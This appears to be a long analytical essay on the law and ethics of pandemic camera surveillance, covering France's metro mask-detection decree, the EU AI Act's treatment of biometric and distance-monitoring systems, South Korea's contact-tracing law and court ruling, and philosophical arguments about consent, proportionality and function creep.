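People can object to processing that an operator bases on the public interest or its own legitimate interests. The operator then has to stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Stopping is difficult when a camera analyses everyone in view. To leave out a passenger who has objected, the software would first have to recognise them, which requires more personal data than the original count.

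The Paris transport operator RATP ran into this problem with software that checked whether passengers wore masks. RATP began a trial in May 2020 at stations including Châtelet and planned to run it for three months. The Connexion's *Cameras on Paris Metro to check on masks* reported that the aim was to collect statistics, not to penalise anyone.

The GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict the right to object if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and serves an important aim such as public health. The French government drafted a decree to restrict this right for mask detection on public transport, and asked CNIL for its opinion.

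CNIL accepted the aim. Operators would use the existing cameras to estimate the share of passengers wearing masks, then play general announcements where too few wore them. They would not use the results to prosecute anyone or to send enforcement staff to the spot. But the regulator warned that routinely analysing people's images could make them feel watched and get them used to intrusive technology.

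CNIL asked that the decree make clear that software would analyse the video automatically, because the draft mentioned only "video protection systems", the French term for security cameras. It also asked that operators tell passengers they could not object. CNIL considered the one-year limit necessary and recommended regular checks on whether the cameras were useful to the health strategy.

The government issued the decree on 10 March 2021, ten months after the trial began. It applied for one year from the following day, according to Automobile Club's *Transports publics le port de masque mesuré par caméra*. It covered only the measurement of mask wearing, and only while masks were compulsory on public transport. An operator that wanted to use the same cameras to measure distances between people would have needed another legal text or a workable way for people to object.

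Maxwell (2021), a legal scholar at Télécom Paris, warned of a ratchet effect, in which each temporary permission makes the next one easier to grant. He reported that CNIL wanted a general law on such cameras instead of separate emergency measures.

RATP (2023) had the opposite worry, arguing in a written submission that transport operators could hardly expect a special legal text for every new system or experiment. It cited a trial that analysed live video to measure how crowded a metro platform was and how passengers spread out along it. Such a system doesn't need to identify anyone, so the complaint has some merit. But if operators could set aside the right to object whenever it was inconvenient, it would give people little protection in public places.

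Data protection law can treat statistics more leniently, but the exception is narrow. The test quoted in RATP's submission is whether the processing is meant to produce aggregate figures for their own sake. A monthly report on crowding might pass, but a system that uses its count to trigger an announcement a minute later probably wouldn't, even if the count is anonymous.

The regulator CNIL maintained in *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) that people must be able to object effectively "at any time" unless a legal text restricts the right. By then France had passed a law for the 2024 Olympics that let camera software detect certain events linked to terrorism or serious threats to safety. CNIL stressed that this law covered only the uses it described, so anyone proposing a distance monitor could not rely on it just because the technology was similar.

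### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. Its three biometric categories are remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Software that only detects people and measures distances belongs to none of them. A city that uses such software to count people in a square has few duties under the Act, apart from helping its staff learn enough about AI to use the system properly.

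In a workplace, the same software may count as high-risk, because the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour as a high-risk use. That probably covers a system that records which packers keep breaking the distance rule, but not an anonymous count of people in the canteen.

Extra features can also change how the law classifies a system. One that estimates people's ages from their faces or bodies to exempt families may be doing biometric categorisation. Re-identification is harder to classify. Software that relies on both a person's coat and their walk could fall under the stricter rules, because a walk is a biometric characteristic even though a coat is not.

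Police face the strictest limits. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited them from using live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority generally has to approve it first. Breaking quarantine is not one of the listed crimes. A police force might argue that an infected person threatens other people's lives, but the Act requires a specific threat, which is much narrower than a general risk of infection.

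The AI Act's ban on live face recognition for law enforcement doesn't apply to a health department acting for its own purposes, or to searches of old recordings, which contact tracers usually rely on. Police could break the Act by using live face recognition to catch people leaving quarantine, but tracers would not break it by searching last Monday's video with the same software. The tracers would still need a legal basis under data protection law for processing faces and test results.

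Face recognition by a health department would be a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems have to test them and document the results, and operators have to supervise them and keep logs. Two people generally have to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which would help catch the wrong names that a large search returns. Public bodies also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

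These high-risk duties do not apply yet. For the uses discussed here, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Use | AI Act in December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people or distances in a street | Support for staff knowledge of AI | No change |
| Evaluating individual workers' distancing | Support for staff knowledge of AI | High-risk duties |
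| Live face recognition by police | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Same prohibition; high-risk duties for permitted uses |
| Face recognition by a health department | Not prohibited | High-risk duties |

The wait could be longer for systems already in use. Under the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system put into service before December 2027 generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that bought face recognition for contact tracing today could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties applied. A careful buyer could write those duties into the contract now.

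### South Korea's infectious-disease law

South Korean law also normally requires consent or a court warrant before anyone collects this kind of personal data. After the MERS outbreak of 2015, parliament made an exception for epidemics. Article 76-2 of the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act lets health authorities collect data about patients and people they suspect of being infected, including their location and card payments, without a court order. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities also collected camera footage.

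*코로나19 팬데믹 동안의 방역정책과 헌법상 기본권의 충돌* (권, 2025), a thesis on pandemic policy and constitutional rights, describes the law's safeguards. Authorities may use the data only for work on infectious diseases. They must notify the people concerned and destroy the data without delay when the work is finished.

Seoul used the power in May 2020, after an outbreak in the nightclubs of its Itaewon district. The city had a list of 5,517 visitors to five clubs but could not contact 1,982 of them. It was checking phone and card data to find them and planned to ask the police to use security cameras if that failed, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Contact Lost' Itaewon Visitor Tracking, Mobilizing Cell Phones and CCTV*.

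Authorities also obtained the names and phone numbers of people whose phones had connected to masts near the clubs, and urged them to get tested. One of these people took the case to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the law was too vague and that being near a phone mast was no reason to suspect somebody of being infected. The complainant also said that the search covered people who had been at no risk, invaded their privacy and could stigmatise those who had been in the area.

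The authorities had already destroyed the data, which would normally have ended the case. 권 reports that the court considered it anyway because the same thing could happen again and the constitutional question was important. On 25 April 2024, the court rejected the complaint. It held that the law had a legitimate aim, used suitable means and kept the intrusion to a minimum, and that protecting lives and health could outweigh people's control over their data.

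권 agrees that the court was right to hear the case, but criticises the delay and calls for clearer limits on what authorities may collect. The ruling came almost three years and nine months after the complaint. By then the emergency was over, so a decision against the government would have done little for the people whose data it had used.

South Korea's approach differs from Europe's partly in timing. EU countries can also pass public-health laws that allow authorities to process sensitive data and restrict some rights, if the safeguards are good enough. South Korea had such a law before COVID-19 arrived, while France took ten months from the start of the metro trial to issue a decree that covered only masks. Passing a law in advance gives parliament time to debate the safeguards, but it also gives authorities a broad power to use in outbreaks that nobody has yet assessed.

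The court ruled on a list of phones near one group of nightclubs. Bucheon's plan would have involved many more people and, with face recognition, biometric data. The ruling strengthens the city's argument that the law permitted its system, but the court did not decide whether automated searches of a whole city's cameras would keep the intrusion to a minimum.

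## Weighing consent, proportionality and later reuse

A city can have the legal power to install a camera system and still be wrong to use it. *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency* (Macnish and Henschke, 2023) collects essays by philosophers and legal scholars who disagree about how much surveillance a pandemic can justify. Most write about contact-tracing apps, and their arguments don't always apply to cameras, because people who can leave their phones at home can't easily avoid being filmed on their way to work.

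### Protecting people from one another

Supporters start from the point that an infected person may pass the virus to strangers who never agreed to the risk, so keeping a distance isn't a purely private matter. Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, argues that privacy is valuable mainly because it helps people run their own lives, which they can only do if they are alive and reasonably well. When privacy conflicts with protecting life in a pandemic, he puts protecting life first. He therefore defends South Korea's decision to combine security video with card payments and phone locations, although he thinks the authorities were wrong to publish intimate details such as patients' visits to "love hotels".

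Sorell also rejects a comparison with mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. In April 2020, Edward Snowden, who had exposed such surveillance in the United States, called the new tracing technology part of an "architecture of oppression". Sorell replies that health agencies work in the open and have much better evidence. Virologists understand why somebody who sat near a patient is at risk, whereas nobody has an equally reliable theory of who will become a terrorist.

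That evidence supports contact tracing in general, but a particular camera system could still identify the wrong people, as a search for close face-to-face contacts would have in the Guangzhou restaurant. A city that relies on Sorell's argument has to show that its own system finds people at risk.

Supporters have a stronger case when the cameras only count people. Sorell distinguishes two theories of privacy. On the control theory, you lose privacy when you lose control of your data. On the attention theory, which he prefers, your data remain private until somebody looks at them. On his view, therefore, a camera that counts passengers and deletes the picture takes away very little privacy. If the camera was already there, the city also isn't filming anyone it didn't film before.

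Cameras also include people whom apps leave out. Fontes, Hohma and colleagues (2022), in *AI-powered public surveillance systems*, point out that many older people lack the phone a tracing app needs, and that collecting less data can be unfair to the people it is meant to protect. Germany's app concealed where an exposure had happened, so health authorities couldn't tell whether precautions had made the meeting safe, and some people may have faced unnecessary restrictions. A tracer with video could see a screen between two people and decide that neither needed to quarantine. But somebody would have to record and watch the video, which would lose the privacy that made counting attractive.

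Software changes what the owner of existing cameras can do with them, which weakens the argument that tracking is acceptable because the cameras are already there. A guard can watch a few streets at a time and will forget most of the people in them, while software can search every street for one person. Seumas Miller and Marcus Smith write that people have no right to go unobserved in a public place but arguably do have a right not to have their movements tracked through their phones. By the same reasoning, a city could count people at a crossing without being entitled to follow one of them home.

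Anonymous counts can also affect people as a group. In her essay on group privacy, Haleh Asgarinia argues that data protection rules built around individuals do little to protect a group that officials single out. If a map shows that one housing estate is unusually crowded, the city might widen the pavements or send police patrols. The residents would have good reason to care which response the city chose, even though the map names none of them.

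### Power that nobody has used yet

Opponents can accept that a system now only counts people and still object to what its owner could do with it later. Patrick Taylor Smith bases this worry on neo-republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A city that could switch on face recognition without asking anyone would have similar power over everyone on its streets, even if its staff rarely looked at the pictures.

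This conflicts with Sorell's attention theory, under which the harm begins when someone looks. A buyer who accepts that theory can prevent much of the harm with strict rules about who may view the video. But if the harm begins when someone could look without being held accountable, the operator also has to give up some control, for example by letting an outside body approve every software update.

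Taylor Smith accepts strong emergency powers if other people can limit them and hold the officials to account. People can be at the mercy of employers, neighbours or anyone else with more power than they have, as well as governments, and a pandemic can make this worse. For example, a packer who can't afford to lose her job may have to work in a crowded room because her manager says so, and she remains in the manager's power if the state can't inspect the room.

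Opponents also argue that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. A distance monitor is supposed to change behaviour, but opponents worry that it could also have unintended effects, such as keeping people away from a demonstration or an addiction clinic. Fontes and colleagues warn that face recognition in public places could have this "chilling effect" and could drive vulnerable groups out of places meant to be open to everyone.

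Researchers often refer to the deterrent effects of surveillance without documenting them, so the evidence is weaker than the frequent mentions suggest. Katerina Hadjimatheou, who studies how undercover policing affects protest groups, is one of the few to examine such effects closely. A headcount probably deters few people if they know it is only a headcount. But people in the street usually can't tell what software a camera is running, so the fear of face recognition could spread to cameras that don't use it.

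### Whether an employee can refuse

Punn and colleagues acknowledge that their distance monitor raises concerns about privacy and individual rights. They suggest asking for consent in advance at workplaces, hiding people's identities and being open about how the system is used "within limited stakeholders".

Suppose a warehouse follows this advice and one packer refuses to be filmed. The camera covers her whole aisle, so the manager can switch it off, move her to an equally good job out of its view, or film her anyway. Only the first two respect her refusal, and if the manager would do neither, asking for her consent was a formality. A buyer could ask whether anyone has refused and what happened to them.

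A union can negotiate better terms than one packer can. It might get the employer to agree never to use the recordings for discipline and to take down the cameras on a fixed date. Those terms would protect the packers, but a majority vote to accept them doesn't mean that those who voted against them have consented.

The other two suggestions need more detail. Even if the software blurred faces, a manager with a staff rota could work out who was in the time-stamped frames that Punn and colleagues' system saves. The "limited stakeholders" would also have to include the workers, because telling only the board and the software supplier how the system works wouldn't help the people it films.

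Even pressing a button to agree doesn't always amount to consent. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Kira Vrist Rønn cite Denmark's tracing app, whose users let health agencies keep their data for as long as the agencies considered it relevant, with no way of knowing how long that would be. The authorities also appealed to people's sense of civic duty. Some critics worried that shame had made refusing too hard for the choice to be free, and an employee whose manager is waiting for an answer is under more pressure than the app's users were.

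A sign in the street doesn't amount to consent either, because people usually walk past it just to get where they are going. It is still worth putting up, since it can tell people who runs the system, what the system records and where to complain.

### Whether consent is the right test

Lippert-Rasmussen and Rønn argue that public-health surveillance may not need consent. They use a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which a gust of wind throws a man down a well, and he will crush someone at the bottom unless that person kills him first. Many philosophers think the person at the bottom may kill him, even though he has done nothing wrong. Others reply that people can't lose their rights because of something they didn't control.

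Lippert-Rasmussen and Rønn don't need to settle this, because they think most people in a pandemic are more like someone who tests a gun by firing it towards a crowd. The shooter doesn't want to hurt anyone but is careless with other people's lives, so the crowd may stop him without his permission. Likewise, people who mix with others and take too few precautions have no right to refuse modest measures such as a tracing app, a test or a short quarantine.

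They still see reasons to ask for consent. People who resent a compulsory app may switch off their phones. Compulsion also implies that the state expects citizens to behave badly, which is disrespectful even if it doesn't violate their rights.

The argument is less convincing for cameras than for apps. It depends on people being careless, but a street camera also films those who wear masks and keep their distance. It also assumes that the measure works and places little burden on people, which has been shown for few camera systems. Lippert-Rasmussen and Rønn also limit it to democracies where the risk of misuse is fairly low. A city that can't meet the last two conditions can't use their argument to dismiss objections.

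Miller and Smith base the case on cooperation. Controlling an epidemic takes many people acting together, and each has a duty to contribute if enough others do. Nobody has to install an app that hardly anyone else uses, because installing it would achieve nothing. If too few people volunteer, the state may be justified in making the app compulsory. Miller and Smith are more cautious about tracking people through phone records, and suggest it might be limited to patients known to have put others at risk.

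If few people install a contact-tracing app, it fails visibly, and the government has to persuade people or change the law. Cameras keep working however many people object. This makes them attractive to a health department that needs to act quickly, but it also means that nobody has to gain the public's support.

Individual consent can't be the deciding test for tracking on a shared street, because one person's refusal would block a measure that everyone else wanted. Officials should still have to get approval from an elected body, show that the system works, and give people a way to challenge what it does to them. At work, consent is worth seeking because employers can ask each person individually, but it shouldn't be the only protection because they can also punish people for their answers.

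### The people in the Oxford video

The pedestrians who appear in many tests of distance monitors had no choice either. The Oxford video comes from a public security camera above Cornmarket Street, a busy shopping street. Ben Benfold and Ian Reid of the University of Oxford used it for research on tracking pedestrians and released it with labels so that other researchers could compare their software. About a decade later, several teams, including Punn and colleagues, used it to test distance monitors.

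The distributors withdrew the video in 2020 because of concerns about the privacy of the people in it, but other teams already had copies. Al-Sa'd and colleagues still used it in work they published in 2022. Fontes and colleagues describe the general problem that copied data can remain in use even after the system that produced it is switched off.

The harm to any one shopper was probably small. Most of the researchers wanted to know where people stood, not who they were. But the video shows that footage can be reused for a purpose far from its original one without anyone intending harm. People who walked past a security camera became test material for pandemic software and had no practical way to find out or object.

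Researchers can avoid this by filming volunteers, but a few volunteers in a room don't behave like a Saturday crowd. A vendor would therefore still need some footage from the real site. The vendor could keep this footage on the operator's premises and delete it after the test instead of publishing it.

### How a health system acquires other uses

Engineers who work on distance monitors have suggested later uses for them. Cristani and colleagues mention detecting depression and unconscious bias from the distances people keep, and Al-Sa'd and colleagues mention studying shoppers' habits. These are only suggestions, but an employer or a shop could find the same measurements valuable after the epidemic. A contract that allows "related purposes" could cover all of these uses.

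Function creep has already happened in Singapore, though with phones rather than cameras. The country's TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, recorded nearby phones by Bluetooth. Fontes and colleagues note that the app deleted records of encounters after 21 days and that observers generally thought it protected privacy well. Ministers had assured the public that the data were only for contact tracing. In January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. The next month, parliament passed a law that let the police obtain the data only when investigating seven categories of serious crime.

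This didn't require redesigning the app, because the police already had a general power to demand evidence and the ministers' assurance didn't override it. The 21-day limit at least restricted how much data they could get. A buyer should therefore ask which existing laws would let the police demand the data, rather than rely on a privacy notice alone.

Pressure to share data would probably be greater with cameras, because police already have uses for them. Fontes and colleagues report that South Wales Police used face recognition at more than 70 events between 2017 and 2019 and arrested 60 people. If a health department had a working citywide network, it would be hard to explain to the parents of a missing child why the police couldn't use it. Even if each new use were reasonable, the city could end up with a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

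Emergency surveillance can also last because few people notice it. Adam Henschke contrasts it with more obvious emergency measures such as lockdowns, which everyone knows are in force and most people want to end. Software on a camera causes no daily inconvenience, so there may be little pressure to remove it. Björn Lundgren adds that governments can make temporary laws permanent even when they have expiry dates, and that temporary use can change what people regard as normal.

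But some systems did end. Norway launched an app in April 2020 that sent users' locations to a central server, and suspended it that June after the country's data protection agency objected. This is good evidence that an independent regulator can make a government suspend a tracking system, but not that governments do so on their own. Britain closed the NHS COVID-19 app in April 2023, when vaccination and treatment had reduced the need for it. Singapore wound down TraceTogether in 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for data from the murder case.

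These examples count against the claim that emergency surveillance never ends. They are less reassuring about cameras, because users could delete an app themselves and see that it was gone, while a camera looks the same after a city removes its software. To show that the software is gone, the city would need to let an outsider check, and publish the result.

### What the public accepts

Public attitudes depend heavily on who holds the data. Sorell cites evidence that people in Britain overwhelmingly trusted the NHS with their health data and preferred central storage for COVID-19 data, although many experts favoured keeping it on phones. He gives less weight to a public consultation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that raised privacy concerns, because only 28 people took part. Consulting so few people can reveal their reasons but not how common those reasons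 are among the public.

Downloads of contact-tracing apps show what people did when they had a choice. Macnish puts downloads at 35% of the population for Germany's app, 17% for France's and less than 10% for apps in the United States, where many states had none. In Denmark, downloads equalled more than a third of the population. Low figures don't necessarily mean people objected to being tracked, since some had no suitable phone and others may have doubted that the app would help.

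Support for one use of cameras doesn't imply support for another. Fontes and colleagues cite studies in which people seemed willing to accept face recognition for law enforcement, but the same people might not want a health department to use it to trace their contacts. A city could ask residents about crowd counting and contact tracing separately, explaining for each who would see the data, how long they would keep it and how often the system would be wrong. Without those details, a survey would mostly measure support for stopping the epidemic.

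Even an informed majority can approve a system because it expects the burdens to fall on other people. The city should therefore also ask the people most likely to be stopped, fined or told to quarantine.

### Who bears the mistakes and the enforcement

In Sydney in 2021, an outbreak of the Delta variant began around Bondi, a wealthy beach area, and spread to poorer suburbs in the south-west with large migrant populations. Katrina Hutchison and Jane Johnson describe how the authorities then introduced tougher measures in those suburbs than they had in Bondi, including compulsory testing for people who left the area to work. The authorities also scanned number plates and brought in more police and the military. Officials denied that distrust of the residents was the reason, and the outbreak had grown by then, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove prejudice, but many residents saw it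 as unfair.

That perception can damage contact tracing. Hutchison and Johnson argue that people who expect officials to disbelieve or punish them will tell a tracer less. Officials may then see them as uncooperative and respond with more surveillance, which gives people further reason to keep quiet. A camera system doesn't depend on what people say, but tracers still need them to answer the phone, get tested and stay at home.

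Cameras also create a new kind of dispute, over whether face recognition software has identified someone correctly. Hutchison and Johnson imagine a woman whose check-in record places her in a café during lockdown, but who says a relative was using her phone. They worry that an official might believe her if she were white and well off but not if she were a poor migrant. The same could happen if face recognition placed her in the café. She would have to persuade the official that the software was wrong, and the official might regard the software's result as more objective than her account.

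People also don't face the same risk of having to have that argument. Fontes and colleagues note that false matches in face recognition vary with ethnicity and gender, and that police who put cameras in areas with more recorded crime will find more offences there. Detection errors have a different effect from false matches. If software misses a child in a school corridor, the child isn't wrongly accused of anything, but the family may never get a warning.

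If wrong matches lead a health department to quarantine 40 people for 14 days each, those people lose 560 days in total. An office worker might be able to work from home, while a cleaner might lose two weeks' pay. Taylor Smith argues that governments should compensate people whom they wrongly confine under emergency powers, even if the officials acted in good faith. Compensation would help the cleaner and give the department a reason to find out how often its system is wrong.

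Older methods can also be abused. Sorell mentions bar staff who used contact-tracing lists to get the phone numbers of customers they found attractive. A paper list in a pub isn't automatically safer than a well-run camera system, although a dishonest employee can misuse only the names from one pub.

### Conditions for a temporary system

Some people take a position between the supporters and the opponents, and would accept surveillance under strict conditions. Sahar Latheef thinks that even compulsory tracing apps can be justified in a severe pandemic. She asks whether a measure is necessary, whether it works and whether it infringes people's rights as little as possible. She also wants governments to distribute the burdens fairly and protect vulnerable groups.

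Taylor Smith adds rules about who controls the power, based partly on the dictatorship of the early Roman Republic. A dictator was appointed for an emergency, usually for no more than six months. The Senate recommended the appointment, but a consul had to make it. The dictator depended on the Senate for money, and his orders lapsed when his term ended.

For a camera system, this would mean that the health department couldn't both declare the emergency and decide to switch on the software. Parliament or the city council would have to approve its use for a fixed period, and it would be switched off unless they voted to renew it. The data would be deleted when the approval expired. People would be able to challenge a quarantine order, and officials would have to answer for their decisions afterwards.

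Opponents can reply that frightened politicians will keep renewing the system. They might, but they would have to do so in public and give reasons. The conditions also require a regulator or court that can stop the system, as Norway's regulator did. In a country without one, nobody can enforce the expiry date, so the opponents' case is much stronger.

### A count at the station and a search of the city

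The remaining question is whether the benefits of a system justify its harms. Macnish warns that governments often compare a new technology with doing nothing, when they should also compare it with other ways of achieving the same aim. For contact tracing, he suggests sending trained local people from door to door. They would need wages and protective equipment, but they could notice when somebody was ill or lonely. The central government would need only totals.

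Frej Klem Thomsen concludes that the standard for weighing a measure's good against its harm should stay the same in an emergency, because lowering it leads to odd results. Suppose a measure normally has to do twice as much good as harm, but only one and a half times as much once a threat reaches 100 units. A programme that prevents 99 units of harm and causes 50 fails, because its ratio is 1.98. One that prevents 100 units and causes 66 passes, with a ratio of 1.52, even though it prevents just one more unit of harm and causes 16 more. Under an unchanged standard, more intrusive measures may still pass in an emergency, because there is more harm to prevent.

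He also argues for judging each part of a programme separately. If one part does 90 units of good and 45 of harm, and another does 10 of each, the package does 100 units of good and 55 of harm. It looks worthwhile, although the second part adds no net benefit. Nobody can measure privacy and health this precisely, but the method is useful. A city that proposes crowd counts, tracking and face recognition together should have to justify each of them.

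A railway company might want hourly counts of the people on its platforms so that it can add trains or close an entrance. A health department might want to use face recognition on every public camera in a city to find the contacts of infected people.

| Question | Hourly counts at a station | Citywide face recognition for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| What could do the job instead? | Ticket-gate data or staff with counters | Interviews, payment and visitor records, video from a single place |
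| How accurate must it be? | Close enough to show when a platform is filling up | Accurate enough to identify one stranger |
| Whom does it affect? | Passengers, without identifying them | Everyone who passes a camera |
| What happens if it is wrong? | A train is too full or an entrance closes needlessly | Someone quarantines needlessly, or an infected contact gets no warning |
| How easily can it end? | The company removes the software and an outsider checks | The city must also delete face data and resist requests for other uses |

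The station count can be proportionate even if its benefits are modest, because it does little harm. The company would have to delete the images at once, leave out very small counts and prevent staff from adding face recognition later. It should first check whether its ticket gates already provide adequate figures. If they do, the cameras would add only information about where people stand on the platform, which may or may not be worth having.

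The citywide search needs much larger benefits to be justified, and there is no good evidence of them. Bucheon, which planned such a system, has published no known results. Suppose interviews and payment records find 90 of every 100 infected contacts, and staff who watch video from the places a patient visited find another 5. If citywide face recognition finds 2 more, only those 2 count as its benefit. The city would have to weigh them against the people it wrongly quarantined and the power to follow everyone else.

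A deadlier disease would strengthen the case for searching the video, but it wouldn't make the software any better at recognising people. Thomsen contrasts an estimated death rate of about 0.7% among people infected with the coronavirus with about 50% among recorded cases of Ebola. The two rates are measured differently, but finding 2 more infected people would clearly matter far more if one of them was likely to die. The department could begin with the video from one restaurant and extend the search only if that found infected people whom the interviews had missed.
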